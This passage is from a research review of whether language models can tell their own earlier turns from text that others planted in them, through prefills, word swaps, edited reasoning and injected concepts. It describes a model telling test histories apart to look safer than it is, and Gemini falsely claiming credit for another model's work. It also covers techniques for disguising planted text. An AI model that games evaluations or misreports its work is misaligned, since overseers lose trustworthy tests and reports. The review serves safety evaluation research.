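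Warning Opus before it replied also raised detection, by 24 to 28 percentage points. But the warning made Opus more likely to abandon positions it had really taken. When the past turn was unaltered, it did so in 12 per cent of trials, up from 1 per cent.

Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 89 per cent of planted reasoning under the standard question, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 caught almost none. The comparison is rough because each model had its own set of questions.

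### Why detection and resistance come apart

Across all the models, places and directions of argument, how often a model recognised the planted text was almost uncorrelated with how often it returned to its own opinion (a correlation of 0.08).

To find out why, Wang and colleagues varied the opinion and the style separately. The planted text argued for or against the model's usual preference, and it either kept its original wording or had been rephrased by another model without changing the argument. When the text argued against Opus 4.5's preference, the odds of resistance were about 32 times higher, but the odds of detection were only 1.7 times higher. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by nearly five and had no clear effect on resistance. The other two Claude models also relied on style to detect planted text, while Gemini 3 Flash relied on the opinion instead.

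Imitating a model's style hid the planted text well. When the writer of the planted text had five of Opus's real answers to copy, detection fell from 34 to 6 per cent for reasoning and to zero for openings and past turns. Resistance fell less. Absurd styles were easier to detect, and Opus caught 93 per cent of planted text in pirate dialect. But a model can miss even an obvious change of style. Gemma 3 27B caught 96 per cent of text in cute internet baby talk but only 1 per cent of text in capitals with rows of exclamation marks.

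Opus also resisted more when its preference was firmer, as measured by how consistently it had answered the question, but its detection rate stayed about the same. Where the forged text ends matters too, because a half-written sentence pushes the model to complete it, while a new question from the user lets it begin a new answer.

The gap between resisting planted reasoning and detecting it widened on more serious subjects. When the reasoning concerned ethics or seeking power, Opus resisted it 87 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for everyday preferences, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67 to 53 per cent. Opus almost never called the text planted in its replies. In one trial, an invented turn condemned the user for waking a niece for school. Opus reversed the verdict but treated the invented turn as its own, explaining that its first response "was overthinking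 it to an absurd degree".

A model's explanation of how it detected a prefill may also be wrong. When Opus reasoned before answering, it cited an odd structure in 97 per cent of its correct detections of planted reasoning. This was typically the visible thinking tag, which it rarely uses for casual questions. But the researchers' printed examples of unaltered answers in this condition contain the same tag, and Opus accepted all the unaltered answers under the standard question. If those examples are typical, the tag alone can't explain how Opus distinguished planted reasoning from unaltered answers.

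These results give little reason to expect the export agent to notice a small factual edit. If someone changed "the library tries three times" to "five times" in one of its earlier turns, the style would stay the same, and the agent presumably has no preference between three and five.

### Credit for work that another model did

Agents' histories are longer than these exchanges and contain many more clues. Wang and colleagues had six models produce coding runs, simulated office tasks and ordinary chats, then asked each model whether it had written a given transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80 per cent balanced accuracy on the coding runs but 52 per cent on the chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41 per cent on the coding runs and 74 per cent on the chats. The wording of the question could affect scores as much as the type of transcript did. Inviting the models to reason lowered Opus 4.5's coding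 score from 80 to 52 per cent and raised Opus 4.6's from 54 to 78 per cent.

Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found and fixed a bug, and Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed the work with the words "I remember the whole thinking process." The researchers suggest that such answers mix authorship with credit. A model that usually succeeds where others fail might reasonably treat success as weak evidence that it did the work, but that doesn't justify claiming a memory it doesn't have, as Gemini did.

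Opus 4.6 made the opposite error, answering "not me" to almost every coding run, including most of its own successful ones. Its balanced accuracy reached 86 per cent when the question described how prefills work and what to look for, so the error didn't reflect a fixed limit on its ability.

Formatting also affected the answers. The hidden tags that the Inspect framework added to GPT-5.2's messages shifted Opus 4.5's attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chats, and by about 8 points in the other direction on coding runs.

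Because each model had produced different transcripts, the researchers ran another test in which 14 models read the same 198 conversations, sometimes with one assistant turn replaced. The models rated how likely the turn was to have come from another source. Given one replaced turn and one original, Opus 4.6 would rate the replaced turn as more suspicious about 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini would do so only about 34 per cent of the time, so it tended to rate the originals as more suspicious. The conversations came from existing datasets, so this test measures whether a model can find a turn that doesn't fit, not whether it can recognize its own writing.

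When the researchers only asked the models to continue these conversations, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 per cent of replies. In one conversation, about a Holocaust denier, the researchers had replaced an assistant turn with an apology for not knowing a piece of software called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100 per cent when asked about that turn, but when asked to continue the conversation, it ignored the apology and offered the user support. An earlier post from the same team, *Prefill awareness* by Africa, Souly and colleagues, also reported that the ability rarely surfaces in normal conversation.

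### Changing a word while the model writes

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, changed the output of 19 open models as they produced it, rather than placing a forged turn in the context before they replied. The models answered 100 simple factual questions. Whenever a model produced the word "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from there. Cetoli tested each model on 10,100 combinations of question and substitute word.

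Cetoli tested whether a swap affected a model's predictions by comparing the model's average surprisal over the eight tokens after the substituted word with its average during a normal answer to the same question. Surprisal was higher after the swap in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats per token.

Three of the 19 models then judged all the replies by majority vote. Depending on the model, 62 to 97 per cent of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Models remarked that a word was out of place in 1 to 46 per cent of their replies. They stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1 per cent of replies overall, and no model did so in more than 1.3 per cent of its replies.

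Replies that mentioned the odd word often explained it innocently. Gemma 3 27B, whose answer repeatedly mentioned scarves, wrote, "I was trying to be playful". Qwen2.5-72B produced "Rowboat" after giving the number of days in a week, then apologised and wrote that it had meant "That's all!". Qwen2.5-14B attributed "doormat" to a typo by the user, who had not typed it. People in choice blindness experiments similarly give reasons for choices they did not make.

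These explanations are false, but they are sensible guesses for a system that has only the text. In ordinary writing, an odd word is almost always the writer's own mistake rather than someone else's edit. The substitutions also continued while the models tried to explain them, which made the true explanation hard to express. One model could only write "Lantern is replaced with lantern". The 0.1 per cent figure therefore probably understates what the models could have reported if the substitutions had stopped and someone had asked.

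The rise in surprise is also weaker evidence of self-monitoring than it may seem, because a sentence with "scarf" in place of "the" is hard to continue no matter who wrote it. Researchers could test this by putting the same garbled sentences in a user message and comparing the effect. If surprise rose more in the assistant turn, that would suggest that the model treats interference with its own output differently. An equal rise would mean only that the model was reacting to garbled text.

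Models whose probabilities showed a larger rise in surprise weren't more likely to comment on the odd word. Gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise, 0.54 nats, but flagged the word in 13 per cent of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had a rise of 0.18 nats and flagged it in 46 per cent.

### Editing the reasoning

Changes to a model's reasoning are harder for it to notice than this, at least in open models. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of the reasoning texts that four models had produced on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They told the models that someone might have changed their reasoning and asked whether anyone had. Accuracy was generally only a little above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and often not reliably above it. On the science and general knowledge questions, most results were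 no better than chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning.

The models did best when the edit inserted a sentence about the Amazon rainforest into an unrelated problem. When the inserted sentence concerned the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, accuracy fell below chance. Without a warning that someone might have edited the reasoning, the models never commented on deletions or replacements. Napa and colleagues describe an earlier, informal study by Bartosz Cywiński and others (2025), who edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics problems. Those models also rarely flagged the edits, though they were more likely to notice ones that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

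The models were about as good at finding edits in another model's reasoning as in their own. On the general knowledge questions, none of the four showed a statistically significant difference. They therefore seem to have looked for faults any careful reader could find, without using special knowledge of how they reason. This may not hold for Claude models, which respond strongly to style, but outsiders can't edit their hidden reasoning to check.

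Even when the researchers told the models what kind of edit they had made and asked where it was, the models often couldn't find it. On the general knowledge questions, they located between 42.5 and 89.5 per cent of the irrelevant sentences, but only a few per cent of the deleted or paraphrased steps. Kimi K2.5 found one deletion because the reasoning went through the answer options in order and skipped from G to I. Most deletions leave no such gap. For example, when a harness removes the export agent's note that it hadn't checked the number of tries, the remaining text still reads smoothly.

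### "Did you mean to say that?"

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten open models about harmful answers that began with a planted opening: "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" For requests where the opening had changed whether the model refused, models said they had intended the answer in 25.3 per cent of cases on average.

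Whether a model appeared to recognise planted openings depended heavily on the question it was asked. Qwen3-14B said it had intended only 12.7 per cent of its answers with planted openings, compared with about 87 per cent of its answers to the same requests without them. This was the largest difference of any model. But when the researchers asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?", it almost always said no, whether or not the opening was planted, and so showed little sign of recognising the planted ones.

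When models rejected a harmful answer, they mostly cited safety or their refusal rules. They could do this by judging that they shouldn't have given the answer, without noticing where their own words began. The 25.3 per cent isn't simply an error rate either, because the model wrote everything after the planted opening, which makes "yes, I meant that" partly true. Nguyen and colleagues' question about intention therefore doesn't distinguish between a model recognising its own words and approving of them.

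### What this means for tests with invented histories

Safety researchers use invented histories because waiting for a model to misbehave on its own could take a very long time. Wang and colleagues used 500 invented transcripts in which an AI agent misbehaved, for example by stealing model weights or sabotaging research. They stopped each transcript partway and let the model take the next step. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94 per cent of the time, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku about 58 per cent.

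The higher score could mean that GPT-5.2 is better at returning to good behaviour, or that it recognised the history as someone else's or suspected a test. When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 afterwards, it said in 88 per cent of cases that it had not written the earlier turns. They had no control for this figure, because they had no transcripts in which Opus had behaved so badly by itself. Opus may have disowned the turns just because they described misconduct.

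A model that recognises invented histories could look safer than it is by behaving well in them but continuing misconduct that is really its own. To pass such tests consistently, it would have to tell the two apart nearly every time, and the standard detection rates for Opus 4.5 fall far short of that. The 95 per cent figure is more worrying because it means a change in prompting can bring out much more of the ability. A model could also look less safe than it is if it took an invented history for fiction and played along.

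Testers need to ask a model directly whether it wrote its earlier turns, because models rarely voice suspicion unprompted and often return to good behaviour without detecting the tampering. They need to ask in several wordings, and only after recording what the model did, because a warning beforehand changes its behaviour. They also need to ask about histories the model really produced, so they can distinguish recognition from a habit of answering "not me".

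Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting the raw requests sent to the model, where hidden tags are visible, and making the planted text more realistic. Imitating the model's own answers worked well against Opus 4.5. They also want developers to track prefill awareness in each new frontier model.

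## What inside the model separates its own text from other text?

Researchers have found two signals inside chat models that help separate a model's own text from other text. The first is a signal for surprise. Unexpected tokens, which are more common in other authors' text, make the model less certain about what comes next. The second is a trace of what the model was going to say, held in its activations for the user's message, which it can later compare with the answer. Most of the evidence comes from *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey's study of open models. Both signals reflect what the model was likely to write rather than who wrote a token, so a model that relies on them can mistake its own unlikely choices for someone else's text.

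### Five models read one another's answers

G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and what causes earthquakes. The models were Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B. Each model then read all five sets of answers, presented in assistant turns, while the researchers recorded its entropy.

Llama and Qwen each had their lowest average entropy, meaning their predictions were most certain, when reading their own answers. A general difference in how predictable the answers are can't explain both results, because both models would then have had their lowest entropy on the same set. Testing Llama alone couldn't have ruled out the possibility that its answers are just easier to predict.

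When Llama read the same answers in user turns or without role tags, it was still most certain on its own, but assistant turns lowered its entropy further. The base version of Llama showed almost no difference between authors. Each of the five models was also still most certain on its own text when the researchers told them to write and read as pirates or as scientists.

G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition because the model's predictions depend on who wrote the text, even though nobody has asked about authorship. "Recognition" may be too strong a word. People can find prose in their own style easy to follow without thinking that they wrote it, and we can't distinguish this familiarity from recognition by measuring entropy.

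### Size and training

Models with about 2 billion parameters were no more certain on their own text than on other models' text. The gap grew with size. At about 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own text, which is equivalent to choosing among 10 to 33 per cent fewer equally likely tokens. Each size class contained only two or three models, mostly from different developers, so something other than size may explain part of the trend.

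To see when the effect appears, G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. Each version read its own text and text by other models. The base version was about equally certain on both. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, it was more certain on its own text in assistant turns, but less certain on its own text in user turns and untagged text. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, it was more certain on its own text in all three formats. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then modestly increased the difference.

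Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation both used text prepared in advance, so a model apparently doesn't have to train on its own output to acquire the effect. G. and Lindsey found this surprising and don't fully understand it. They suggest that training on assistant turns makes a model more confident in those turns, so its own tokens are less surprising, which makes it more confident still.

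None of this makes an agent more careful with its own claims. By Ortega and colleagues' argument, an agent should not treat a number it guessed as evidence. An agent that only becomes more certain while reading its own text has not learned this, and the added certainty might even make it more likely to rely on its guesses.

### From surprise to entropy

To find out how a single token changes a model's certainty, G. and Lindsey kept the context fixed and varied only the last token. They computed the model's entropy H, appended one of 20 tokens ranging from the likeliest to less likely ones, and computed the entropy H′ of the model's next prediction. With S as the surprise of the appended token, the results roughly fit a straight line:

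(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The left side is the relative change in entropy. On the right, (S − H) / H is how much the token's surprisal exceeded its expected value, as a fraction of that value. The coefficient a is how strongly entropy changes with that excess, and β is the relative change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

In the export agent's case, "three" was a third less surprising than expected and "five" was a third more surprising. If a were 0.3 and β zero (values chosen for illustration), "three" would lower the entropy by 10 per cent and "five" would raise it by 10 per cent. The model itself would write "three" half the time and one of the two less likely numbers the other half, so these changes would cancel on average. If someone else always wrote "five", each one would raise the entropy. The formula therefore describes one way a model could become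 less certain on other people's text without identifying its author.

The value of a was similar when a chat model started its answer to a question, when the same model read web text, and when its base version read web text. β was near zero for web text but strongly negative in the chat setting, so there the entropy fell even after a token that was as surprising as expected. G. and Lindsey measured this only at the start of answers, where one word can determine much of what follows, so the size of the drop may be different in the rest of an answer.

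A fitted line can't show that the model uses surprise internally, so G. and Lindsey grouped tokens by how surprising they had been to Llama and averaged its activations within each group. This gave them a pattern for each level of surprise. They then steered the model by shifting its activations towards one of these patterns while it processed a text. High-surprise patterns raised the model's entropy and low-surprise patterns lowered it, even though the text stayed the same. This is good evidence that the surprise signal affects the model's certainty, though the researchers attribute only part of the difference between a model's own text and other text to it.

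The researchers found activation patterns for entropy in the same way, but steering with them had little effect. Moving the activations across a range corresponding to 0.93 nats of entropy changed Llama's actual entropy by 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text. Llama's uncertainty can therefore be read from its activations, but changing them along these patterns barely affects it.

The patterns also pointed in almost unrelated directions depending on whether Llama or a small Qwen model had written the assistant turns in a chat. Something besides the amount of surprise therefore differs in the activations. It could be authorship, or just the difference in style between a 70-billion-parameter model and one with 3 billion. G. and Lindsey say they don't know how the model determines whether it is reading its own text.

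### A plan before the first word

G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each of eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". For every prompt, the chat model's answers covered a narrower range of topics than the base model's. This is part of the evidence that Llama settles on a topic before its first word.

They then took openings, such as "Haggis is", that Llama had written for specific prompts and placed them after the open-ended prompts. In all eight subjects, Llama's entropy over roughly the next 300 tokens was higher than when the same opening followed its original prompt. (One sentence in the paper has this reversed, but the figure, section heading and discussion are all consistent with higher entropy.) The base model's entropy fell instead, presumably because naming a food narrows an open-ended question.

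### Swapping the stored activations

G. and Lindsey also asked Llama directly whether its answers had been prefilled. They told it there was a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. Llama had to answer a question, check its answer for signs of a prefill, and end with a verdict. The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values for one user message with those for another, without changing the words of the conversation.

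When Llama had chosen a food freely, it correctly reported no prefill. When the researchers then replaced the cached entries for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis", it incorrectly reported one. The swap produced this error in all eight subjects, though not at every moment they tried it.

The same swap could also hide a real prefill. In five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After the researchers swapped in entries that matched the prefill, the probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

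The swap worked even when the researchers made it after Llama had finished its answer and was about to examine it. The activations for the answer were unchanged, so the model must make the comparison when it produces its verdict. This is one reason G. and Lindsey conclude that the verdict and the change in entropy come from different mechanisms. Surprise affects entropy at each token, whether or not anyone asks about authorship.

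Their other reason comes from a more direct test. At each layer, they calculated how the swap changed the information that later tokens drew from the user's message. They split that change into a component along the patterns for surprise and entropy and a remainder at right angles to them. Adding only the surprise and entropy component did not change the verdict, while the remainder alone reproduced the whole effect of the swap. This would help explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found that surprise was a poor guide to which texts a model claimed as its own.

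The two mechanisms may still share some inputs, since an opening on the wrong topic both raised Llama's entropy and led it to report a prefill. Models can also use cues other than topic to detect planted text. Wang and colleagues found that Claude models relied mainly on style.

Llama could be checking its answer against the question alone, which would explain the swap more simply than a stored intention. The cached entries for "Describe haggis" contain the question as well as any plan for answering it, so after the swap an answer about haggis fits the question and looks genuine, while one about pizza looks planted. This doesn't explain everything, because before any swap Llama flagged "Haggis is" under a prompt that allowed any food. But replacing the entries for the whole message can't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the question.

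### Planting the word "bread"

Lindsey had earlier run a related experiment on Claude models, planting a single concept instead of replacing the activations for a whole message. The model read an ordinary sentence and had to name the word it thought of. Lindsey prefilled the answer with a word such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 typically said it was an accident.

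To plant the concept of bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when someone asked it to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. Adding the difference to the activations for the sentence before the prefilled word made Opus 4.1 more likely to accept "bread" as a word it had meant to say. The model also made up reasons for having thought of bread.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Planting the concept that matched the prefilled word made models less likely to disown the word, and the effect was larger than with an unrelated concept. Planting the matching concept after the word, in the question about whether the model had meant it, had no similar effect on Opus 4.1. One would expect these results if the model compares the word with something it had computed earlier. Lindsey suggests that attention heads, which fetch information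 from earlier tokens, may make this comparison. In the comparator model of human action, a match between predicted and actual sensation similarly marks an action as one's own.

Planting "bread" could also have changed how the model understood the sentence. If the sentence seemed to be about bread, "bread" would be a reasonable answer even without a stored plan to say it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence word for word. This shows that the model could read the text, but it doesn't rule out a change in how the model understood it. Under either explanation, the model's verdict depended on earlier activations and not just on the visible words.

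Activations can preserve the effects of such an intervention. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers altered the activations of an open Qwen model only while it built its cache for the first turn, and its later predictions still contained a signal of the change. They acknowledge that a lasting effect doesn't prove the model recognises it.

### Noticing that something is odd

Most criticism of Lindsey's work concerns a different test, in which Lindsey planted a concept and asked whether the model detected an "injected thought". Under the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials where Lindsey planted nothing.

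*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that injecting a concept into Llama-3.1-8B made the model more likely to answer "yes" even to an unrelated question. After adjustment for its usual preference for "no", the model appeared to detect injections with up to 97.3 per cent accuracy. But the same injections increased its preference for "yes" almost exactly as much when the question was whether people can breathe underwater without equipment, so the model showed no sign of detecting injections in this test.

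The model did much better on questions where a bias towards "yes" wouldn't help. When the researchers planted a concept in one of ten sentences, the model identified the sentence up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83 per cent accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers intervened in later layers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) similarly describes an experiment by Godet in which a model detected injections better than chance without having to answer yes or no.

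Larger open models seem able to detect that a concept has been injected without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of usable replies, and neither model reported an injection in any of a few dozen control trials. But when Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time.

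Even these reports partly reflect a tendency to agree. During injections, Qwen also sometimes agreed that it could feel hands, or that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. In the layers where the evidence for detection was strongest, it agreed with such claims less often than it reported real injections.

Lederman and Mahowald originally argued that the models had direct access to their own states and weren't just inferring that something was wrong. Their evidence was that a model under injection reported injected thoughts in itself more often than in another model whose conversation it read. They lost confidence in this after a follow-up. The prompt about the other model had been much longer, and a similarly long prompt about the model itself also produced few reports. With a short prompt about another model, the difference shrank but often remained, so the question is still open.

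Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models could tell tampering with their activations from an odd prompt. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials, even when instructed to distinguish the two. A general ability to detect unusual internal states, without identifying their cause, would explain this. An agent with that ability could notice a strange assistant turn, but couldn't tell from this alone whether someone else had written it or the agent had made an unusual choice.

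None of these critics repeated Lindsey's test with prefilled words, and their objections apply less well to it, because a general alarm or a bias towards agreement should not depend much on whether the planted concept matched the prefilled word. But the critics do show that a model's correct report about an intervention can come from something much simpler than knowledge of its own thoughts.

### A secret choice that need not exist

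Another experiment casts doubt on the idea of a stored intention. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told each model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked for the choice, the models gave answers spread across the ten options.

In repeated runs, everything up to the final question was identical, so the model's activations up to that point were identical too. They could not have contained option 3 in one run and option 7 in another, so the particular choice was fixed only when the sampler drew a token for the answer. The models may still have favoured some options, but that preference would have been the same in every run.

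The models could keep to a secret choice once one existed. When Shkolnikov wrote into the context that the choice was number 8, they assigned that answer a probability of about 99.9 per cent. When the sampler selected an option and Shkolnikov added it to the conversation, the models' later preference matched it in about 99 per cent of cases. After the sampler had made a choice, the models also explained why they had made it, although no earlier decision existed.

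The same reasoning applies to Llama's plan for a food. The cached entries for the prompt are computed before the first word of the answer is sampled, so they are the same whether the sampler then produces "pizza" or something less likely. They can contain a strong leaning, which is enough for G. and Lindsey's results, but not which food the sampler picks in that run. Corollary discharge in people, by contrast, is a copy of the command for the actual movement.

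A check against such a plan can therefore reject the agent's own text or accept someone else's. Suppose the export agent was most likely to write "three" but the sampler drew "five". The agent's own "five" would match its plan poorly, while a "three" planted by someone else would match it well. The error should be smaller in longer passages, because each token the model writes becomes part of the context for its next prediction, but it matters most for a single number or name, where style also gives the least help.

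### Long agent runs

None of these experiments tested an agent on a long task, and the models G. and Lindsey used were much less capable than current frontier models. During a long task, surprising tool results might raise an agent's entropy when it returns to its own text, or each assistant tag might restore its confidence.

The finding about stored plans is even harder to extend to agents. In G. and Lindsey's test, the user's message came immediately before the answer. An agent's later steps usually follow a tool result, and its plan for each step may depend on everything since the original request. Researchers could look for the plan by replacing the cached entries that cover the latest tool result, then asking the agent whether it wrote the message that followed. They would also need to repeat the test after compaction, because the model then computes new activations from the summary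 and loses any plan stored only in the old ones.

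## Do a model's own mistakes lead it into more mistakes?

As an agent works on a task, its context fills with its own earlier output, including its mistakes. Models that answer without reasoning first make more mistakes when their context already contains some. It is much less clear whether it matters that the mistakes are their own, because most experiments don't compare them with the same mistakes from another source.

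### Explaining a wrong first answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. They asked 500 questions of each kind. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" before working anything out, and GPT-4 was right only 16.6 per cent of the time.

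The models then justified their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 wasn't prime because it equalled 13 × 745 (which is 9685). When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no. ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent. Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing. Since a model can often recognise such claims as false, they think it makes them to stay consistent with its first answer.

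However, the separate questions were also easier, and the right answer to every question about a factor was "no", so a model that tended to say no would have done well on them. The experiment also doesn't show that the model had to give the first wrong answer itself for more mistakes to follow. Researchers could test this by telling a model that a friend thinks 9677 isn't prime and asking it to explain why. If it invented factors just as often, the wrong answer would be causing the later mistakes regardless of who gave it.

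Asking the models to think step by step removed all errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10 per cent for primes and 30 per cent for flights. But about 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, because an error partway through the reasoning could lead to others. Many current models reason before they answer, so they no longer have to commit to an answer in the first word.

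### Why researchers have to plant the errors

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and has a 1 per cent chance of making an error at each. It will make one error on average. Now suppose the chance rises to 5 per cent after the first error and stays there. About 63 per cent of runs contain a first error, and an average of 36.6 steps come after it (counting flawless runs as zero), so the expected number of errors is:

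0.63 + 0.05 × 36.6 ≈ 2.5

The chance of a flawless run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, in both cases, because the higher error rate applies only after the first error. A benchmark that counts only flawless runs therefore can't show the difference.

Errors can cluster even if none of them causes another. An agent on a hard task will make several errors, and errors may also become more common late in a run just because the context is longer. To show self-conditioning, which is a rise in a model's error rate caused by earlier errors in its context, researchers have to vary those errors while keeping the task and context length the same.

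### A running total with planted errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a task whose steps are all easy. The prompt gave each of 100 common words a value between −99 and 99. In each turn the user supplied one word, and the model had to add its value to a running total and reply with only the new total. A turn counted as correct if the total changed by the right amount, so one early error didn't make every later turn wrong.

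All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, went 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, and this loss had to come from the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, which was self-conditioning.

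Larger models performed better over many turns. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But even these models got worse as the share of errors in the history rose.

Training models to reason before answering kept their earlier mistakes from leading to more, at least on this task. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors had no effect. Writing out the steps wasn't enough by itself. Gemma 3 models that did so still got worse when the steps in their history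 contained errors.

Gemma 3 12B also kept going for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and keeping fewer turns helped more. This works for a running total because the task requires only the latest total, but the export agent would lose the user's request if it dropped old turns.

Today's agents usually reason before they act, so they may be much less prone to this kind of self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 per cent resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. They admit that these judgements are subjective, and nobody had varied the errors in those runs.

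### Does it matter whose mistakes they are?

The researchers made up the wrong totals in this experiment, so it shows that errors in assistant turns lead to more errors, but not that the model has to have written them. To test whether the label matters, researchers could put the same wrong totals in messages from another participant. To test whether authorship matters, they could keep the assistant label and compare the model's own errors with equally large errors from a different model. If accuracy fell by the same amount in every condition, the model would just be responding to bad examples.

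Models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, and Sinha and colleagues lean towards the view that a history full of wrong sums acts as examples of adding badly. This differs from an auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model believes its own earlier claim. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) similarly reports that agents copy their earlier replies as if they were examples to follow, and do so more when the context is longer.

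If models are imitating, they should also pick up habits from correct text by other people. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model given its own earlier radio messages with one given the real controllers' messages. Under simple prompts the two did equally well. Under one overloaded prompt, the model given its own messages got steadily worse. At one point it answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handover that it made correctly when given the real messages. But the real messages contained wind and air pressure readings, and models that had just read them began to supply such readings with invented values.

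*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that external text alone can cause errors. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed a list of records and numbered each one, making no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs.

Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own earlier lines, without the irrelevant text. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. By Sinha and colleagues' scoring, it made no new mistakes, because it still added one each time. Carrying an old error forward is a different failure from making errors more often, although either can spoil the result for an agent's user.

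When a message before each record stated the true count, the model returned to that count within two steps, even though its own history contradicted it. This doesn't show that the model can tell which number is right, because the count in the message was always correct. Serval could test this by putting a false count in the message and leaving the model's history correct. If the model followed the false count just as readily, then it would be giving its own output no special weight and following the most recent or most explicit statement.

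### Conversations that take a wrong turn

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in ordinary conversation. A simulated user gave models tasks, such as maths problems and requests for code, one piece at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39 per cent lower on average than when models saw the full description at once. Models tended to guess at missing details and attempt a full answer too early, and once they had gone wrong they didn't recover.

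Something other than the models' own replies may cause the drop. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users express and how models interpret it. It proposes having a second model restate the user's messages as explicit instructions. If that gap is the main problem, models should do poorly on requests that arrive in pieces, even when their earlier replies are left out of the context.

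*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested this with five models by replaying 2,973 conversations in which the user gave the task in pieces. The replays kept the user's messages but replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged." The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving the task in pieces had lowered the models' scores by 0.186 on average, so hiding their earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

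That small average combines large effects in both directions. On tasks scored as right or wrong, hiding the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most when the model had to call functions and did harm when it had to write code. Replacing the replies with filler of about the same length gave almost the same result as replacing them with the single word, so the gain didn't come from a shorter context. Rerunning the model would also have turned some failures into successes, but in a check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, hiding the replies did much better than rerunning the model with its history unchanged.

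The harm often came from particular replies. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 64 per cent of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, but well over half of the replies they tested made no difference. Late replies mattered no more than early ones, so a harness can't use position to find the harmful replies.

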